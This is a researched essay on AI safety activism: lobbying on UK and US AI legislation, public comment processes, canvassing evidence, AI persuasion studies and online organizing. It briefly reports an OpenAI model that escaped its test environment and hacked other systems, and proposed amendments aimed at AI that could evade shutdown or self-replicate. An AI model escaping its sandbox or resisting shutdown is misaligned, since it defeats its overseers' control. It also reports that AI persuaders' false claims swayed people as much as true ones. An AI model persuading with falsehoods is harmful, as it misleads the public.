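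In Britain, anyone can send written evidence to the committee of MPs that goes through a bill line by line, but only invited witnesses can speak. When the committee on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill met on February 3, 2026, representatives of four firms that sell technology or security services (Cisco, Darktrace, NCC Group and Amazon) shared one 46-minute panel, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2026).

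### What happened to the state AI bills

An organization in California can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and finding witnesses. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, so activists' ideas were in the bill before its first hearing. In August 2024, legislators weakened the bill by dropping a planned new regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic had requested both changes in a detailed letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

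No one seems to have traced a change in SB 1047 to the people who lined up to support it. They could only state a position, while Anthropic could name the provisions it wanted changed and offer legislators the prospect of less industry opposition.

Encode also co-sponsored the bill's successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Activists had wanted all three, as well as independent audits, which were in the July text but not in the law. The bill drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened, so the activists can't claim sole credit for the provisions that passed.

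New York's committees rarely take public testimony on individual bills, so supporters of the RAISE Act had to rely mainly on letters and lobbying. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The most important negotiation for volunteers to follow came after that vote. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban before signing the bill in December, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The signed law still requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

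### PauseAI UK's evidence on the cybersecurity bill

The British bill has the clearest documented link between an activist group and a legislative text. In January 2026, PauseAI UK (2026) sent the committee more than 20 pages of evidence. The group mentioned that it wants a pause but did not ask for one, because the bill was about protecting essential services such as power and water. It argued that because the bill would classify incidents by size and duration, a new kind of AI failure could be overlooked and might then recur elsewhere.

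PauseAI UK supplied exact wording for its amendments. Companies would have to report new kinds of AI failure, including near misses, and the national cyber incident team would have to pass technical details to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours. Operators would also have to be able to shut down an AI system and keep basic services running without it. The group considered the lack of this last requirement the most important gap, because a hospital or power company with no fallback has a reason to leave a faulty system on.

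On February 5, the committee debated the reporting amendments put forward by Iqbal Mohamed, the MP who had opened the Westminster Hall debate. Some matched PauseAI UK's text word for word, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows. Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, presented them in Mohamed's place without having discussed their precise purpose with him. Spencer talked mostly about criminals using AI to break into systems, whereas PauseAI UK had mostly been worried about AI failing inside those systems. The group couldn't correct him through written evidence.

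The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give one source of risk undue priority. Spencer withdrew the amendments without a vote.

Stronger proposals followed. The shutdown amendment that ControlAI had helped MPs draft had no government endorsement, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. By August, two members of the House of Lords had proposed a similar clause, with prison terms of up to two years for operators who failed to prepare for a shutdown. One of them, Baroness Kidron, also proposed that certain AI products get the AI Security Institute's approval before release in Britain. Approval would require showing that the products couldn't evade shutdown or replicate themselves dangerously. Both clauses appear in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand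 Committee* (2026). Kidron's explanatory note cites an international campaign for AI "red lines," so advocates' ideas had again made it into a proposed amendment.

In October, the government changed its position. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyber risks and loss of control, including through the reporting of near misses. A week later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government left the details to later regulations and a consultation with industry.

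That is close to part of what PauseAI UK had requested nine months earlier, but the group may not have caused it. Anthropic's Mythos model, the pressure from the Lords and Jacob Coxon's resignation all came in between. The idea also predates the group's request. In its own evidence, PauseAI UK cites a 2023 briefing in which two British research centers called for AI developers to share information with regulators. The group can most defensibly claim that it put specific wording before the committee and made the minister answer it. The planned consultation gives it another chance to influence the details.

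### When an agency has to answer

In US rulemaking, an agency turns a law into detailed requirements. It publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, usually accepts comments for 30 to 60 days, and then issues a final rule that explains its choices. The agency must respond to any comment that raises a significant problem, such as a factual error that would undermine the rule, but it doesn't have to do what most commenters want.

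In the 1970s, the Food and Drug Administration set heating requirements for smoked fish to prevent botulism. An industry association commented that the heat would make whitefish impossible to sell. The agency didn't respond to that point, and in 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor. One comment was enough because it raised a point the agency needed to address. The agency could have answered a thousand copies of it with a single paragraph.

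Few of the AI processes open to public comment have been rulemakings.

| Process | What officials were producing | Did they have to answer comments? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal on very large models, 2024 | A binding rule requiring developers to report on training and safety tests | Yes, before a final rule, but the department never issued one |
| California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, 2024–25 | Binding rules for businesses that use software to make major decisions about people | Yes |
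| Commerce Department request on openly released models, 2024 | A report to the president | No |
| White House request on the AI Action Plan, 2025 | An advisory plan | No |
| UK cybersecurity bill, 2026 | A law, with written evidence going to a committee | No |

The Commerce Department proposal came closest to the concerns of AI safety groups. It would have covered models trained with computation above a certain threshold. A useful comment might have shown how a developer could stay below that threshold and still build a dangerous system. If Congress creates a federal AI regulator, volunteers with that kind of knowledge should have many more chances to use it.

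### The 10,000 responses to the White House

The White House took public comments on its AI Action Plan from February to March 15, 2025. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. The think tank IFP used AI to sort them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), which found that about 93% came from individuals and about 95% of those concerned copyright. Most were very short and negative.

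The plan appeared in July and did not mention copyright. *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the plan also left out a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, both common requests from organizations. The plan did reflect many organizations' calls for AI education and more energy infrastructure, which the administration already favored.

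The plan included a little of what AI safety advocates wanted. IFP counted 605 recommendations about gathering evidence of AI's risks, including research into how models work and tests of what they can do, and the plan supported both kinds of work. It did not include a pause or a binding limit on frontier development. Companies and universities also wanted more research and testing, so there is no good way to tell whether activists were responsible for those passages.

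The plan didn't mention copyright despite comments from nine thousand people, but this doesn't prove that public comments never work. The White House had no duty to answer the comments, and the plan could not have changed copyright law. In his speech announcing the plan, President Trump argued against enforcing copyright so strictly that it would hold back AI. He may well have known what the artists wanted and disagreed.

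How a response is classified can also depend heavily on the software that reads it. IFP judged that over 90% of the individual responses, more than 8,000, had no real substance. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to discard responses without meaningful policy input and removed only 485. In an earlier check of two models, they almost always gave the same answer about what type of organization had written a response, but differed on its outlook on AI roughly 15% of the time. A commenter can reduce the risk of misclassification by putting the request in the first sentence.

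### What moves agencies

Businesses seem to have more influence on rules than citizens do. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Agencies tended to make the changes business commenters wanted, but not those other commenters wanted. An earlier study of 11 rules by Marissa Golden (1998) found no general bias toward business, so the size of the advantage may depend on the agency and the subject.

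Part of the explanation is that companies know what a rule would cost them and can pay lawyers to explain this in the agency's terms. Companies also get involved earlier. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency published its drafts, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did. When a volunteer first hears of a rule at the start of the comment period, companies may have been discussing it with the agency for years.

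Businesses and Governor Newsom objected that the first draft of California's rules on automated decisions was too broad, and the agency writing them narrowed the rules to software that replaces human judgment or nearly does. Labor and privacy groups had wanted wider coverage. The governor's involvement makes it hard to tell how much the businesses' written comments contributed to the change.

Steven Balla and colleagues have studied more than a thousand mass comment campaigns at the EPA, in which organizations gather identical or nearly identical comments from their supporters. In *Lost in the Flood?* (2020), they found that the agency was less responsive to these campaigns than to more technical comments. The study was observational, so the difference may arise because campaigns ask for bigger changes, which an agency would resist even if an expert proposed them.

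A large number of comments can still show officials that a decision will hurt them politically. In 1997, the Department of Agriculture proposed standards that could have allowed food labeled organic to be irradiated, genetically engineered or grown with sewage sludge. It received more than 275,000 comments, many of them form letters, and ruled out all three. The commenters had some advantages that AI campaigners often lack. They were responding to a specific draft, the department had the power to change it, and organic farmers and shoppers largely agreed on what they wanted. The label would also have had little value if organic shoppers had stopped trusting it.

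### How comments fail

Some comments arrive too late for the debate they are meant to inform. PauseAI UK's evidence had been available for two days when MPs debated its reporting amendments on the afternoon of February 5. Eight other submissions appeared only that day, and Microsoft's appeared on February 24, the committee's last day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Microsoft can probably get a minister's attention in other ways, but a volunteer group that misses the debate on its clause may have to find a member of the Lords and start again.

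Others ask for something the officials can't decide, or can't decide at that point. During the February 5 debate, Spencer asked whether the government still planned a general AI bill, and the chair cut him off because the question wasn't relevant. Officials will probably have even less patience with a volunteer who responds to a narrow consultation by arguing for a global treaty. She could mention the treaty in one sentence and spend the rest of the page on the draft under consultation.

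Fake comments give officials a reason to distrust the real ones. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments and letters in favor of repeal, many using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million comments under invented names.

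Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, isolated about 800,000 comments that were not form letters or copies and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. The commission repealed the rule anyway. It said it had relied on comments with substantive legal and factual arguments, so counting only the genuine comments would probably not have changed the result.

Language models can now write fake comments that don't look alike. In 2019, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments received. When he asked people to pick out the machine-written ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments. Models have improved since, so varied wording is weak evidence that comments came from different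 people, as it is with letters to lawmakers. The value of a comment from a named engineer who attaches test results the agency can check doesn't depend on how many comments are filed.

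## Leafleting, street stalls and conversations with the public

Few people will ever file a comment with an agency or visit a lawmaker's office, so volunteers approach the rest in the street. Handing over a leaflet takes a few seconds, a chat at a stall a minute or two, and a longer conversation ten minutes or more. Volunteers may want a stranger to become more worried about AI, to care about it more than about other issues, or to join the group. A person can easily do one of these without the others. Since most people already worry about AI, volunteers who only get people to agree that it is worrying may add little.

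### Leaflets

A leaflet changes people's views only if they take it, read it, find it convincing and still remember it weeks later, and nobody is there to answer their objections as they read. It would probably have to be one of several reminders to make them care more about AI. Getting people to join is simpler if they are already worried, because the leaflet only has to give them a date, a place and a link. Handing out leaflets before a local talk or protest is therefore a sensible use of time. A group could check whether this works by printing different sign-up links on its leaflets and posters.

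Animal advocates have relied on leaflets for much longer than AI safety groups. Menbere Haile, Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a pro-vegan pamphlet at an American college, described in *Changing Hearts and Plates* (2021). In records of about 200,000 meals over two academic years, the pamphlet had no detectable overall effect on what students bought. Men bought slightly less poultry and fish at first, and women slightly less beef, but both effects were gone after two months. Giving up meat is harder than changing an opinion, so a leaflet on AI might do better at changing what people think. But a group that wants its readers to campaign is also asking them to change their behavior.

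### Stalls, queues and standard talks

People who stop at a stall have usually noticed the banner and have something to say about it. In a minute or two, a volunteer can find out who is already worried and ask for an email address, but can hardly explain why a system smarter than people might be hard to control. At PauseCon in Washington, one local organizer described talking to people waiting in line at a music festival, and many in the audience started planning to do the same. People in a queue have time to talk, but they can't easily leave, so a volunteer should accept the first "no".

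Another organizer at the conference had run a stall with a petition. People saw "AI" on the banner and asked whether the stall was "pro or anti." When the answer was something like "anti-AI" or "pro-human," many signed immediately.

These signatures show that many people dislike AI enough to sign something against it. They are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because someone who signs before reading may be angry about a data center or a lost job. If the organizer later told a congressional office that all the signers wanted a treaty to halt frontier AI, a staffer who phoned a few of them might hear something different. It would help if the organizer asked "What worries you most?" before each person signed and wrote down the answer. The organizer could then ask whether the person would come to a meeting, since most people who sign things don't.

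A talk holds people's attention for much longer, but it reaches only those who choose to come. The best evidence on talks like PauseAI UK's standard one comes from a March 2026 event at Harvard, described in Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

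About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 51% to 57%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points, and nobody's estimate fell. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. (AI experts seem hard to move by other means too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those who read short texts on AI safety became slightly more worried, but the change could have been due to chance.)

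The survey had no comparison group, and everyone answered the second round before going home, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. People may also feel that they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Even before the talk, 93% thought that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. A local group would probably change more minds by taking its talk to a parents' association or a church than by advertising it to people who already follow the subject.

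### When strangers can change a voter's mind

Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and found that contact with voters had no average effect on votes in general elections, but it did work in some other settings. In ballot measure campaigns, it raised support for the campaign's side by about 3.2 percentage points on average. Kalla and Broockman think contact has more influence there because voters have no party label to follow.

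Leaflets followed the same pattern in North Carolina in 2016. Canvassers talked with voters about other races, then encouraged them to take leaflets about the races for governor and state Supreme Court. Support for the canvassers' preferred candidate rose by roughly nine points in the Supreme Court race, which had no party labels. Any effect on the race for governor was too small to distinguish from chance. These voters had just talked with a canvasser and answered a survey soon afterwards, so a leaflet handed out without a conversation would probably do less.

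Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI hasn't become a strongly polarizing issue. In that respect it is still more like a ballot measure than a race for governor. If the parties eventually take opposite sides, volunteers may find people harder to persuade. But people they persuade now may not stay persuaded. In several of the general-election experiments, contact months before the vote persuaded people at first, but the effect had faded by election day.

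### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental conversation in which the canvasser and the voter exchange personal experiences. The canvasser asks for the voter's view without criticizing it. In a campaign on immigration, she might then talk about an immigrant she knows and ask the voter about a time when someone showed him compassion. She waits until after this exchange to correct misconceptions, explain her own view and ask whether the conversation has changed his. The idea is that people resist stories less than arguments, and change their minds more easily when nobody is judging them.

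The main evidence comes from three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters (Kalla and Broockman, 2019, *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*). In the immigration experiment, canvassers reached 2,374 people at their doors. Some had the full conversation, which included arguments and stories and averaged 11 minutes, some heard the arguments without the stories, and the rest had a brief chat about something else. On average, people strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies after the full conversation, compared with 29% after the unrelated chat. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The full conversation's effect on attitudes was still detectable about four and a half months later, even though President Trump was campaigning against immigration at the time.

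The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, followed voters for a month. In one, phone calls averaging under seven minutes also worked, but only about half as well as conversations at the door. In the other, canvassers who showed a short video of a transgender woman telling her story did about as well as those who also exchanged stories of their own.

Later work suggests that the story matters more than the listening. In *Listen for a change?*, trained canvassers talked with 1,485 people about immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story and whether she listened attentively. The story still had an effect five weeks later. Attentive listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but didn't make her more persuasive. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023)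 compared kinds of story and found support for those that let people hear about someone else's experience. A volunteer who is short of time would therefore do better to keep the story than the attentive listening.

It is less clear which story an AI safety volunteer should tell. These experiments dealt with prejudice against groups of people, so a canvasser can always describe someone from the group, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Volunteers could talk about how AI has affected their own work, or why they became frightened enough to volunteer. Either might make people more worried, but no AI safety group seems to have tested this with a comparison group.

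### Whether to open with extinction

Existing tests of AI messages mostly suggest opening with concerns closer to people's daily lives than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people and messages about extinction had the least. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced.

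The same team also cites its June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Similarly, when Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked Americans why they rejected the 2023 statement on extinction, the most common reason was that other things mattered more. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. A volunteer who answers technical objections well may therefore not be addressing people's main reason for disagreeing.

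All of that research came before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and extinction may be easier to bring up now that so many people have heard of it. How people react may also depend on when a volunteer mentions extinction in the conversation. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions to each message. In the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and the firm didn't randomly assign people to hear the story in different orders.

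None of these tests tracked whether people joined a group or wrote to a lawmaker. The Harvard survey mainly measured what people believed, the five-country survey measured salience, and the message tests measured how people reacted. A message about jobs could do best on all three measures and still recruit people who leave when they find out that the group mainly talks about extinction.

A volunteer group could compare opening messages at almost no cost by tossing a coin at the start of each hour at a stall to decide whether volunteers open with AI's effect on jobs or with the risk of extinction. For each message, the group would count how many people left an email address and how many of those later came to a meeting. A dozen groups might learn something useful if they shared a year of results, though a single afternoon would prove little.

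### When a chatbot does the persuading

AI can now persuade people better than professional canvassers can, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm £140 an hour to argue for policies by text message. Half of them had held about 10,000 or more persuasive conversations. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers shifted people's agreement by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In another experiment, canvassers and AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21.

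The contest favored the AI because canvassers normally talk face to face. The AI wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than champion debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

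The results also raise doubts about storytelling. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But in the deep canvassing experiment on immigration, arguments without stories had no effect. The results may differ because stories work better in person, or because feelings about a group of people are changed by different things than opinions on policy are.

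Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. An AI safety group would have to get strangers to spend 14 minutes typing to a chatbot, which was the median length of the policy conversations with paid participants. It would also have to explain why it uses AI to argue for slowing AI down. The industry could also run many more chatbots than the group.

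The most important result for volunteers is that the effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Volunteer hours per lasting change of view

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any AI safety group. It divides one hour by the number of lasting changes that a volunteer produces in that hour:

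hours per lasting change = 1 ÷ (conversations per hour × share of people who change × share of the change that lasts)

| Case | Conversations per hour | People who change, per 100 | Share that lasts | Hours per lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 4 | 73% | 11 |
| Fewer conversations | 1.5 | 4 | 73% | 23 |
| Smaller effect | 3 | 2.2 | 73% | 21 |
| Faster decay | 3 | 4 | 5% | 167 |

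Three conversations an hour is a guess that allows 11 minutes for each one, plus time at unanswered doors. The effects are loosely based on the immigration experiment, where strong support for pro-immigrant policies rose by 4 points. Support of any strength rose by 2.2 points, which could have been chance. The 73% is the share of the one-week effect on policy views that remained after three to six months. The 5% is the share of the human persuaders' effect that remained in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

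Halving any of the three inputs doubles the hours. Decay makes the most difference because the two studies' estimates of it differ by a factor of nearly 15, while the other inputs in the table vary by a factor of about two. Using the pessimistic figure for all three, a lasting change takes about 600 hours. The true number could be higher, because the human effect in the later study may have faded to nothing. The calculation also leaves out travel and training, and the organizations in the immigration experiment spent about two months preparing.

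A group that wants to know whether its conversations are worth the time should therefore put most of its effort into follow-up. Asking people at the end of a conversation whether they have changed their minds wouldn't show whether the change lasts, which is the most uncertain part. Calling them three months later, along with similar people whom volunteers didn't talk to, would be more work but could show whether a lasting change takes 11 hours or 167.

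### Persuading strangers or organizing the already worried

PauseAI UK has mostly chosen to recruit volunteers and start local groups among people who are already concerned about AI, rather than try to convince more of the public. It doesn't think persuading the public is what it does best at the moment, partly because other organizations already spend heavily on mass communication and partly because it expects progress in AI to worry people without its help. Its standard talk is meant to persuade, but it also lets the speaker find out who in the room wants to help.

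Recruiting at stalls is a better use of time if the recruits stay. Suppose a group spends 20 hours running a stall to recruit one person, who then volunteers for two hours a month. After a year, the recruit has given 24 hours and may have recruited someone else. If most recruits leave after one meeting, the group would have done better to spend the time writing to lawmakers. None of the groups seems to have published the figures needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

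Groups still need to do some persuading. They will eventually run out of people who are already worried enough to join, and those people may be unusual in ways that put others off. Opponents may also win over some of the majority who now agree with the groups. Persuasion probably makes the most sense just before a decision, such as a vote on a data center ballot measure, because the effect has little time to wear off.

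Choosing whom to talk to can also matter a great deal. In one state, the political organization Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters, which brought it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*. Few volunteer groups could afford experiments on that scale, but their members already know some promising people to talk to. Wiblin's first suggestion is that readers share their concerns candidly with friends, family and colleagues, because people take cues from those they trust. He also suggests looking out for acquaintances who are starting to worry and giving them something specific to do.

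A volunteer at a stall can do the same with a stranger. Someone angry about AI could phone her representative's office before leaving the stall, much as constituents did in Bergan's Michigan experiment. Her call would count even if she later forgot the conversation.

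## Organizing online

A person may find an AI safety group through an online post, join its chat server or mailing list, do one small thing such as sending an email, and eventually take on regular work. People drop out along the way, sometimes because they lose interest or because nobody in the group replies to them.

### Where people drop out

No group seems to have published figures that follow the same people from the first stage to the last. The figures in the table come from different campaigns, so dividing one row by another wouldn't give a dropout rate.

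| Stage | Published figure | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a post | Over 100 million views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post | How many viewers looked for a group |
| Applies or joins | About 200 volunteer applications a month to PauseAI | How many people join its chat server, or ever post there |
| Takes a small action | An estimated 1,000 or more emails in one French campaign | How many people sent them |
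| Turns up in person | About 150 PauseAI supporters at the London march of February 2026, after 227 online sign-ups | How many came to anything else |
| Works regularly | More than a hundred paying members in France | How many of them volunteer, and for how long |

The closest thing to a turnout rate comes from the London march, where attendance was about two-thirds of sign-ups. At a protest in June 2025, more than 100 people signed up and about 75 came. These figures come from one commenter, and some people attend without signing up, but most people who sign up do seem to come. Groups probably lose more people earlier, between seeing a post and signing up for anything.

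*Bowling Online* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey about civic causes in general. In the survey, 125 people, about 36% of the sample, said something online had moved them to act in the past year. Of these, 83% had learned more about an issue and half had donated money, but only 17% had volunteered and 14% had gone to a rally or protest. The volunteers made up about 6% of everyone surveyed.

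The groups cause some of the losses themselves. PauseAI has more newcomers than it can take in, so some keen applicants may never get a task. Others get a task that is too hard. The co-founder of PauseAI Australia whose first meeting went badly had spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician. The chapter now offers to send an experienced volunteer to a newcomer's first meeting, or to hold the meeting for them. One volunteer in Tasmania wrote a single letter, was offered a meeting and asked a more experienced member to go instead.

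Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Damon Centola for a more general explanation. Easy actions can spread between people who barely know each other, but people usually take a risky or controversial public stand only after hearing about it repeatedly from people they trust. If that is right, a viral post can bring in thousands of signatures but very few organizers.

### From a chat server to a task list

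PauseAI started on Discord, a free app where a group can run its own server with text and voice channels. That suited a group without an office or much money. Its first online recruits held weekly calls, and new national groups then started the same way.

The server was a poor place to run an organization. Around twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction, and different ones came to each meeting. New messages in a busy chat soon bury a decision, and anyone who was away may not know about it. After a change of leadership in December 2025, PauseAI moved its decisions into Notion, a program for shared documents and databases, with the rule that anything not written down doesn't exist. A small paid team now makes the decisions, with advice from a council of senior volunteers. Decisions are easier to follow this way, but volunteers who used to help make them in the chat may feel that the group is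 less theirs.

Groups can also mistake lively online discussion for progress. PauseAI's *Email Builder*, an older tool for writing to politicians, warns that people who discuss AI risk on Discord or Twitter are mostly talking to those who already agree with them.

PauseAI UK built a platform called Catalyse to help newcomers move from discussion to action. Volunteers can join or start a project, such as a local event, a piece of research or a visit to a politician. They claim tasks that fit their skills, location and free time, and log what they have done. On a chat server, newcomers have to ask what needs doing and hope that somebody answers. PauseAI is considering using Catalyse across the whole federation, but nobody seems to have published how many volunteers use it or finish the tasks they claim.

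### One-minute emails and other small tasks

PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, finds a supporter's political representatives and gives her a message to edit and send in under a minute. Each national chapter chooses its own targets. Activoice's *Getting Started* guide describes using AI to write a separate message for each recipient. The tool also handles phone calls and social media posts.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians overlook clumsy prose in a voter's letter because the letter shows that she took the time to work out whom to write to and what to say. Activoice saves time by working out both for her, so her email is weaker evidence that she cares.

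Da Rui and Fournes don't report participation numbers for the first Activoice campaign. The French chapter's supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails in a later one, "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses worries about employment to start a conversation about larger risks. If each supporter wrote to five decision-makers, about 200 people sent emails, roughly twice the chapter's paying membership. The emails were only part of the campaign, which also included demonstrations in three cities, a survey that Le Monde covered and more than seventy personal testimonies.

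Microcommit, a website that gives people small tasks to help with AI safety, has more than 1,500 users, according to its maker, Torchbearer Community. These users have reviewed 8,500 requests, an average of fewer than six each. Torchbearer also reports 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". Adding this figure to ControlAI's own total would probably count some messages twice.

AI can also save effort without replacing the supporter's own reasons. *Using AI to streamline your political advocacy*, a forum post, describes talking into a phone for about eight minutes, collecting facts about the representative and having an AI turn both into draft emails. This takes longer than Activoice, but if the representative's office called back, the constituent could defend everything in the email.

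Some online campaigns set a final target and work backwards from it. In November 2026, Ben AI Safety posted *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, which asked Californians to phone their state representatives in support of recommendations that the governor's office had just received. The plan was for 50 calls by December 1, 203 by January 1 and 23,552 by May 1, so the total would have to quadruple in each of the first two months. By comparison, PauseAI UK doubled its protest attendance every seven months, by its own generous count. Ben AI Safety took the final target from Dickens's model of messaging campaigns and considered that many calls likely to produce a law. That is far too confident, because the model is based on a few experiments with unrelated bills.

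### Rapid alerts

Da Rui and Fournes expect political change to come in bursts, when an event suddenly brings many people into a movement and politicians briefly become willing to act. A group that needs two weeks to write an email and find a target may miss the chance. To respond faster, PauseAI uses a rapid-response system that sends volunteers an explanation of the news.

Many volunteers said the alert about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, helped them understand the news and explain it to people they knew. Da Rui and Fournes don't say how many people received the alert or contacted a politician afterwards. Coxon's resignation in September would have been a much better test, but PauseAI doesn't seem to have published any results from it.

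In *Memo*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) proposes Firebell, a group whose only purpose would be to raise the alarm about AI. Members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" by talking to their families, posting online or ringing bells outside AI companies. A leaderboard might track who recruits the most people. Rewarding recruitment could help the group grow, but it could also fill it with people who joined as a favor to a friend.

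### Posts, creators and advertisements

In a November 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, Wiblin asked ordinary people to post their views on AI repeatedly on every major platform. He mainly wants to change how journalists and officials see public opinion, rather than to persuade other users. He thinks journalists and officials judge public opinion by what they see on X, where fake accounts make support for the AI race look more common than it is. In his view, there are too few experts to correct that impression.

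The argument is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence that such posts change what officials believe. Few of the House offices in Abernathy's survey recorded Facebook messages, though a staffer can notice the public mood without recording it. Posting is probably worth a few minutes to someone who is already on X. A person with half an hour would do better to phone her representative, whose office can at least check that she is a constituent.

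Posts can also damage relations with allies. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, uses X to tell people who work at AI companies that their work is wrong. In the comments under da Rui and Fournes's article, the group's development director defended this, arguing that people who join those companies otherwise hear mostly praise. One of the people Elmore has criticized replied that her personal attacks on other safety advocates make it hard to work with the group. PauseAI may suffer too, because the public is unlikely to tell the two organizations apart, as another commenter pointed out.

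Popular creators can reach far more people than volunteers can. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* campaign, whose supporters include Mark Rober and the Kurzgesagt channel, asks people to sign a call for a global slowdown through international agreements. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, but many people subscribe to several channels and most subscribers won't see any given video. It isn't clear whether anyone paid the creators to take part. The campaign asks for a postal code so it can send each signature to the signer's representative, which makes the list more useful to a lawmaker's office than a total alone.

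A campaign can word its demands so broadly that almost anyone would sign. The international campaign group Ekō wants a million signatures for *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), a declaration that AI should serve humanity and that powerful companies should be accountable. Someone could agree with all of it and still oppose a pause in AI development. Signers also receive Ekō's later messages unless they opt out, so the group can find out which of them would support stronger demands.

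Advertising has to make strangers care and then tell them what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched a video campaign in November, with plans for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a forum user objected that the video makes people feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, without explaining why superintelligence might cause it. Another user thought the video would work because enough people already distrusted AI companies. Comparing visits to the campaign's website from places with and without the advertisements would help show whether the campaign works.

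Luck and timing may matter more than any of these tactics. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that earlier warnings about AI didn't spread because people weren't yet receptive to them. By September, in this account, a series of AI incidents and breakthroughs had changed that, and Coxon's post spread.

### Fake accounts and the charge of manufactured support

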